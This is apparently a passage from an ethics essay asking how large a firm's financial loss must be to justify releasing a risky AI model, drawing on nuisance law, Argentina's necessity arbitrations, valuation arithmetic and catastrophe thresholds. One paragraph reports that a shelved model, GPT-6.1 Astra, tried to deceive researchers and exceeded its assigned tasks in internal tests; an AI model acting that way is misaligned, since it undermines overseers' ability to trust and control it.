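Judges have let investment and jobs count when the harm is to property. In Boomer v. Atlantic Cement (1970), people living near a cement plant outside Albany, New York, sued over its dirt, smoke and vibration. The trial court found the plant was a nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with other people's use of their land. Until then, New York's courts had been willing to stop a nuisance whatever the cost to the polluter. In 1913 they ruled against a pulp mill worth more than $1 million to protect a farmer losing about $100 a year.

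The cement plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while the neighbours' permanent losses came to $185,000. New York's highest court gave up the old rule because the gap was so large. It ordered the company to stop polluting unless it paid the neighbours for their past and future losses, and the plant stayed open. The only dissenter, Judge Matthew Jasen, would have given the company 18 months to end the pollution. He thought his colleagues were in effect selling a licence to continue a wrong. He also worried about the dust's effect on people's health, which the majority left to the government.

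If the $45 million is the good at stake and the $185,000 is the harm, the ratio is about 240 to 1. This overstates the imbalance, because the company could have sold some of the plant and the workers might have found other jobs. But the court plainly treated a large economic loss as a reason to let a wrong continue. This fits Zamir and Medina's idea, from their treatment of contracts, that financial stakes can justify infringing a right that protects financial interests. The majority put public health aside, so the ruling doesn't support extending this reasoning from dust on a neighbour's land to deaths.

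The court in Boomer also made the company pay first. A similar order to the AI firm would require it to pay each person the $1.25 that the risk to them is worth. The neighbours in Boomer received what their land had lost in value, but if the disaster happened, the million people killed would each have received only $1.25.

### Argentina's defence of necessity

International law has a closer equivalent to a threshold. In the 1990s, Argentina attracted foreign investors to its gas industry by promising that gas companies could set their charges in US dollars. During the economic collapse of 2001 and 2002, the government cancelled the promise and froze the charges in pesos, which soon lost most of their value. CMS and LG&E, two American energy companies with shares in the Argentine firms, took the country to arbitration under an investment treaty. Argentina replied that the emergency had left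 it no choice.

A state that pleads necessity must meet the test set out in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other states involved or of the world as a whole. The plea also fails if the state contributed to the emergency. The treaty had its own, shorter clause, which allowed measures necessary for public order or for a country's essential security.

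In 2005 the CMS tribunal accepted that an economic crisis could in principle amount to a state of necessity, but it ruled against Argentina and ordered it to pay CMS $133 million. It thought the crisis was severe but fell short of total collapse, and that the government had other options and had contributed to the crisis through its own policies. In 2006 the LG&E tribunal decided that the same crisis had put Argentina in a state of necessity from December 2001 to April 2003. It relied mainly on the treaty's clause and held that the investors had to bear their own losses for those 17 months. One arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, sat on both tribunals.

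The disagreement was partly about law. A committee that reviewed the CMS award in 2007 criticised the tribunal for treating the treaty's clause and the general test as the same, though it had no power to overturn the award for that reason. But the two tribunals also disagreed about how bad a crisis had to be, and whether this one was bad enough. Ellis raises the same problem about the number of hostages.

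Their reasons help the AI firm's critics more than the firm. The LG&E tribunal pointed to unemployment of about 25%, half the population living in poverty, hospitals that had run short of basic supplies, and riots in which people died. It didn't treat a fall in national income as enough in itself. This is close to the view that economic losses count through the hardship they cause. The obligation Argentina broke was also to investors, so it sacrificed their returns to protect its people, whereas the AI firm would do the reverse.

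A firm can't plead necessity under these rules because it isn't a state, but the conditions are a fair check on its argument. A missed profit is hardly a grave and imminent danger. The firm could protect the workers by paying them instead of releasing the model, and it created the risk to its lenders by borrowing against a product it hadn't yet shown to be safe. The release would also endanger an essential interest of everyone else. Under a threshold that works like the necessity test, it therefore isn't enough for the good to be m times the harm.

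### Why intuitions and rulings are only partial evidence

Philosophers often test a principle against judgments about cases, and revise one or the other until they fit. Ryazanov and colleagues describe their work as a contribution to this method, but add that an act doesn't become permissible because most people think it is. Consistent judgments can still depend on the wrong things. The philosopher Peter Unger, whom Gold and colleagues cite, imagines a driver who refuses to take a bleeding man to hospital because the blood would do $5,000 of damage to the car's seats. The man loses his leg, and most people think the driver behaved very badly. Yet most people don't think it wrong to ignore a letter from UNICEF asking for $100 that would save 30 children.

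Unger concludes that our immediate reactions are a poor guide to what matters. Someone could reply that the driver is the only person who can help the man, while many people receive the letter. But if we react differently partly just because the man is in front of the driver and the children are not, people will also be too lenient towards an AI firm, whose victims nobody can yet name. The mock jurors may have been too harsh because they knew that someone had died.

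British and Chinese participants differed in how many would act, but not in how many thought acting was morally wrong, which raises a similar doubt about the numbers. Gold and colleagues suggest that a belief in letting events take their course explains some of the gap. If so, a survey that asks people what they would do may partly measure their attitude to fate, and a multiplier calculated from it would differ between countries for reasons unrelated to the victims.

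Judges have some advantages over survey participants, since they hear both sides, give reasons and know that their decisions will affect real people. But they answer narrower questions. The New York court decided what remedy the neighbours could have, and it never withdrew the finding that the plant was a nuisance. The tribunals decided whether Argentina owed money under a treaty, but a government can be legally excused for a wrong act or owe compensation for a right one. Likewise, a ruling that an AI firm need not stop would not settle whether it had wronged the people it endangered.

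## How large a financial loss would have to be

Court rulings and surveys don't settle how much the AI firm would have to lose before it could justify the release. Anyone who has chosen a multiplier and a price per life can calculate the amount, provided they count only real losses and count each one once.

### Counting a loss once

A share entitles its owner to part of a firm's future profits, so its price is roughly what investors would pay today for the profits they expect, which economists call the present value of those profits. If a delay costs the AI firm $200 billion in expected profits, its shares lose about $200 billion in value. These figures measure the same loss, so adding them together would count it twice and double B.

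The loss can also appear in another company's accounts. Amazon is one of the biggest investors in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter was due to Anthropic. If Anthropic's value fell, Amazon's would fall too, and so would the value of a pension fund that owns Amazon shares. Adding up the losses of Anthropic, Amazon and the fund would count some of the same money three times. Economists avoid this by counting only what households end up losing.

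Bills can mislead in a similar way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A firm with commitments this large has good reason to fear a delay, but it owes the money whether it releases its model or waits. B should therefore include the lost income that would have paid the bill, but not the bill itself.

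A delay also postpones most profits without destroying them. Suppose that a firm's future profits are worth V today, and that all of them arrive a year late. If r is the interest rate investors use, then

loss from a year's delay = V × (1 − 1/(1 + r))

At 5% interest this is 4.8% of V. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that Anthropic's IPO in November valued it at $1.5 trillion. If all its future profits came a year late, its shareholders would lose about $71 billion, or $136 billion at 10% interest. The invented firm's $200 billion loss would therefore fit a one-year delay at a company worth about $4 trillion, at 5% interest, or at a smaller one that also lost customers for good.

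### Customers who go to a rival

The size of the loss also depends on what those customers can buy instead. Suppose a customer pays the firm $100 for a service that is worth $130 to her and costs $60 to provide. The firm gains $40 and she gains $30. If the firm waits, she pays a rival $95 for a slightly worse service, which is worth $120 to her and also costs $60 to provide. The rival gains $35 and she gains $25. The firm has lost $40, but the combined loss to the firm, the rival and the customer is only $10. If no company offers the service, the full $70 gain is lost.

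If the $200 billion shrank in the same proportion, the world's loss would be $50 billion, or 5,000 lives at $10 million per life. The release would then fail with a multiplier of 10. If every AI company waited, the loss would grow to $350 billion, or 35,000 lives, although $150 billion of that would be benefits to customers, which the original example excluded.

AI companies have the opposite reason to prefer slowing down together. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said in September that AI development needs to slow down. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus as meaning that the company won't slow down alone. A company that slows alone loses customers as well as time, so its investors lose the most in that case, even though the world loses the least because the customers can switch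 to competitors.

If customers move to a rival whose model is just as likely to cause a disaster, the firm's delay saves nobody, and H shrinks along with B. But the firm should be cautious about relying on this argument. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that if companies judge their own risks against the systems they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will.

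### The break-even sums

If the $200 billion is a real loss, the sum that would just reach the threshold is

break-even loss = m × expected deaths × dollars per life

With 1,000 expected deaths and a multiplier of 100, B has to be worth 100,000 lives. At $10 million per life, the loss would have to be $1 trillion. If only the deaths caused by lost income count, at one per $100 million, it would have to be $10 trillion. The table gives the required losses for other multipliers.

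| Multiplier | Lives B must be worth | Loss needed at $10 million per life | Loss needed at one death per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| 10 | 10,000 | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| 50 | 50,000 | $500 billion | $5 trillion |
| 100 | 100,000 | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| 1,000 | 1 million | $10 trillion | $100 trillion |

The last figure is about ten months of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. The table has no column for someone who ranks lives above money, because no financial loss would be large enough for her.

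A defender of limited aggregation would still ask how the loss is spread. A $1 trillion loss shared equally among 100 million savers is only $10,000 each, which may be too little to compare with a death.

A year's delay would rarely cost one firm $1 trillion. By the formula above, at 5% interest, the firm would have to be worth $21 trillion, or 14 times what investors paid for Anthropic. A firm worth less would lose $1 trillion only if it permanently lost most of its business, and rivals would then gain much of what it lost.

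### What real slowdowns have cost

In September 2026 OpenAI decided on safety grounds not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed on September 28 that it was holding the model back (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and in internal tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, which was only a few weeks old, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. So the company lost only what customers would have paid for a better model for a month or two.

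The US government forced the year's other big slowdown on Anthropic. On June 12 it barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then the company's newest models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until July 1. Customers kept access to all its other models, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) had promised.

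Mowshowitz's figures give an upper limit on what this cost. He puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter, or $127 million a day. If the company had earned nothing during the 19 days, it would have missed $2.4 billion in revenue. At $10 million per life, that is equivalent to 240 lives. With a multiplier of 100, avoiding such a loss could justify imposing 2.4 expected deaths, but not 1,000.

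Investors might have lost far more than the missing revenue if the order had damaged Anthropic's prospects. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated the effect on Anthropic's value while the models were still offline. In its *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), the middle estimate of Anthropic's value 90 days after its IPO hardly changed, at around $1.1 trillion. The low end of the range fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the models returned. FutureSearch didn't change its forecast of $93 billion in yearly revenue by May 2027.

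The actual price was higher than the middle estimate. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at $965 billion in May, before the order, and about $1.5 trillion in November. Other news also moved the price, so the rise doesn't prove that the withdrawal cost Anthropic nothing, but it is hard to find a lasting loss near $1 trillion. However, the suspension lasted 19 days, much less than a year's delay, and Fortune thought that foreign customers might drift to suppliers in their own countries, which could do harm that takes longer to show.

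### What a market crash would cost

An industry-wide pause could cost investors more, because it might change what they expect from AI as a whole. Share prices had already fallen in late 2026, amid doubts about AI companies' value and turmoil at the chip maker Nvidia. Carbonaro (2026), in *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners*, reports that between October 6 and November 20 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell nearly 12%, and Nvidia's shares fell 47.5%.

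Economists at the insurer Allianz have estimated the effect of a larger fall. They put the potential loss to American households at $27 trillion (Randall 2026, *US households hold record wealth, but AI poses a $27 trillion risk*). The estimate assumes a 25% drop in the S&P 500, which would wipe out about 14% of households' net worth and might cause a recession (方 2026, *AI財富熱潮恐讓美國家庭面臨27兆美元蒸發風險*).

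At $10 million per life, a $27 trillion loss is worth 2.7 million lives, more than the 1 million needed to favour the firm with a multiplier of 1,000 and 1,000 expected deaths. But one firm's delay wouldn't cause a crash of that size, and a fall in share prices is partly a transfer between households. A retired couple selling shares get less for them, while a younger worker buying the same shares for her pension pays less. The country as a whole loses the goods and services it no longer produces, and share prices can fall a long way without much change in those.

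The fall in spending gives a better idea of what people give up. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) uses an estimate that Americans spend about 2.7 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose. It considers a $3 trillion fall in the market, which by that estimate would cut spending by $81 billion. That alone wouldn't stop the economy growing, though Econbrowser adds that a disorderly fall would create uncertainty and reduce spending further. An end to the AI building boom would also do less damage than its size suggests, because American companies import much of the equipment.

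The same 2.7 cents applied to the Allianz figure gives

$27 trillion × 0.027 = $729 billion less spending a year

Adding the $729 billion to the $27 trillion would also be double counting, because households bear the loss of wealth by spending less.

If money counts only through the deaths that lost income causes, treating the $27 trillion as lost income gives 270,000 deaths, while using the fall in spending gives about 7,300 a year. Even the lower figure is probably too high, because the richest tenth of American households own about 88% of shares and can cut their spending without going short of food or medicine. A crash could still kill people by putting them out of work. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026) projects substantial falls in spending if the S&P 500 drops by 25% to 50%, with important effects on the wider economy.

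### A 1% risk to everyone

A 1% risk of death to everyone means 80 million expected deaths, which come to $800 trillion at $10 million each. That is nearly seven years of the world's output, and more than two and a half times the $300 trillion that Randall reports the world's households hold in savings, shares and other financial assets. Even if every company on Earth went bankrupt, the loss would be too small to reach the threshold with a multiplier of 1.

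We can also turn the sum round and ask how large a risk of killing everyone a given loss would justify. All 8 billion lives come to $80,000 trillion at this price, so

largest acceptable risk = loss ÷ (m × $80,000 trillion)

To save $200 billion, the AI firm could impose an extinction risk of at most 1 in 400,000 with a multiplier of 1, or 1 in 40 million with a multiplier of 100. Even to prevent the $27 trillion crash, the limits would be about 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 300,000. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than 8 billion separate deaths should set these limits lower.

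The $10 million figure is the value of a life in the United States. If that value rises in proportion to income, the worldwide figure would be about a sixth as much, or $1.7 million, because output per person is roughly $15,000 in the world and $90,000 in the United States. At that value, 80 million deaths come to $133 trillion, a little over one year of the world's output. This is also far more than any AI company's profits.

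The lower price does make the release permissible in the original example if the multiplier is 100. At $1.7 million each, 1,000 expected deaths cost $1.7 billion, and the $200 billion loss is 120 times as much. But the investors' dollars have to be adjusted for income too. If the investors live like average Americans, and a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, each dollar they lose matters a sixth as much as a dollar lost by an average person in the world. The $200 billion then counts as $33 billion, which is again only 20 times the cost of the deaths. Lowering the price for the victims without also discounting the investors' dollars favours the richer side twice.

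### A prize of $13,500 trillion

One loss is large enough to compete with a 1% risk of extinction, and it is the loss of everything advanced AI might produce. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put a price on this in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He imagined that general-purpose AI, able to do whatever people can do, would give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living by the measure of a rich country. World output would rise about tenfold, from $76 trillion a year to $750 trillion. At 5% interest, the present value of the extra income is

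($750 trillion − $76 trillion) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $13,500 trillion

That is 17 times the $800 trillion. If the only alternative to taking the 1% risk were never building the technology, the gamble would meet the threshold with a multiplier of 16.

A slowdown only postpones the gains, so a year's delay costs one year of the extra income, which at 5% interest is worth about $640 trillion today. Because this is less than $800 trillion, even someone who recognised no constraint should wait if the extra year would remove the whole danger. If the technology takes twenty years to spread, Russell's estimate falls to $6,800 trillion, and a year's delay would cost only about $320 trillion.

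The comparison is closer than it looks, however, because waiting may not remove the whole danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the size of the risk depends on how developers train and test their systems. The comparison therefore depends on how much the delay reduces the risk. If a year's work only halved the 1% risk, it would avert 40 million expected deaths, or $400 trillion, which is less than the $640 trillion cost of waiting. A multiplier of 2 would be enough to reverse the result again.

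The worldwide price also changes the result. It puts the deaths at $133 trillion, so a year's delay costs almost five times as much as the danger it removes, and an early release passes with a multiplier of 4. But most of Russell's extra income would go to people who were already several times richer than they are today, and each extra dollar would be worth less to them. If an extra dollar is worth half as much when income doubles, a tenfold increase is worth only about 2.3 times today's income. A year's delay then costs $167 trillion, and an early release fails with a multiplier of 2. If an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much when income doubles, the delay costs about $65 trillion, and an early release fails even with a multiplier of 1.

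If everyone at risk shared in Russell's prize, it would be a much better reason for taking the risk than an AI firm's profits are. But a firm can't credit all $640 trillion to its own release unless delaying that release would hold back the whole technology by a year, which is implausible for a company with capable rivals.

### Catastrophes measured in deaths and dollars

A firm might reply that lawmakers and AI companies already treat money and lives as comparable, because they define a catastrophe as either a number of casualties or a sum of money. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, including incidents in which an AI model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in 2025, drew the line at 100 people or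 $1 billion, and they later rewrote it along the lines of California's law. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, draws the line much higher, at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Dividing the money by the people gives an implied price.

| Definition | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Implied price per person |
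|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |

The figure for OpenAI is very imprecise. The price is $22 million if "thousands" means 9,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, but $450 million if they mean 2,000 and $900 billion.

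None of these figures is the price of a life. Serious injuries count the same as deaths, so the California figure is $20 million per casualty, and a death alone would presumably be worth more. The drafters also chose round numbers to decide when precautions should begin. The definitions don't permit a company to kill 50 people to save $1 billion. Someone who thinks no amount of money makes up for a death can still want the government to hear about a billion-dollar cyberattack.

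The dollar figures in these definitions measure damage that an AI system does, so they belong in H, while the profits a firm misses by waiting could only belong in B. A cyberattack that empties bank accounts takes money that people already hold and never agreed to risk, whereas a delay withholds money that investors hoped for but knew they might not get. Hurka makes the same distinction for the economic effects of war.

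Counting property damage therefore makes the release harder to justify. Suppose the disaster in the original example would also destroy $5 trillion of property. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, this adds $5 billion to the $10 billion cost of the expected deaths. With a multiplier of 50, the firm would need to lose $750 billion by waiting to justify the release, up from $500 billion. If missed profits counted as damage under California's law, however, the firm's own delay would amount to 200 catastrophes.

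Koessler and her co-authors describe a common system in which regulators in other industries set two limits on risk. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the limits, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Money counts only in this middle range, and the cost must exceed the benefit by some multiple to excuse the company.

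Whether the AI firm's risk is acceptable depends on which kind of limit we apply. Many regulators allow an activity to give any one person a 1 in a million chance of death each year, and the firm's 1 in 8 million is well within that. They set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable chance ranges from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The firm's chance of killing a million people is 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times higher than the most generous of these limits, and the accident would kill a thousand times as many people. Most of these regulators would therefore reject the risk without considering what the delay would cost.

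The shipping industry comes closest to counting a company's income. According to Koessler and colleagues, maritime regulators decide how much benefit an activity must bring for each death it risks, and they took the ratio from aviation, using airlines' revenue to measure benefit. But the revenue stands for what passengers get out of flying, since people rarely pay more for a ticket than the journey is worth to them, and not for shareholders' profits that could make up for deaths. Koessler and colleagues doubt that the method would suit AI, because revenue may leave out benefits such as scientific discoveries.

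They also suggest, as an example, that a company's risk limits might cover only the direct effects of its AI and exclude workers who lose their jobs to it. A firm that set its limits this way and then counted the 20,000 jobs it would cut if it waited would be counting lost jobs only when they helped its case.
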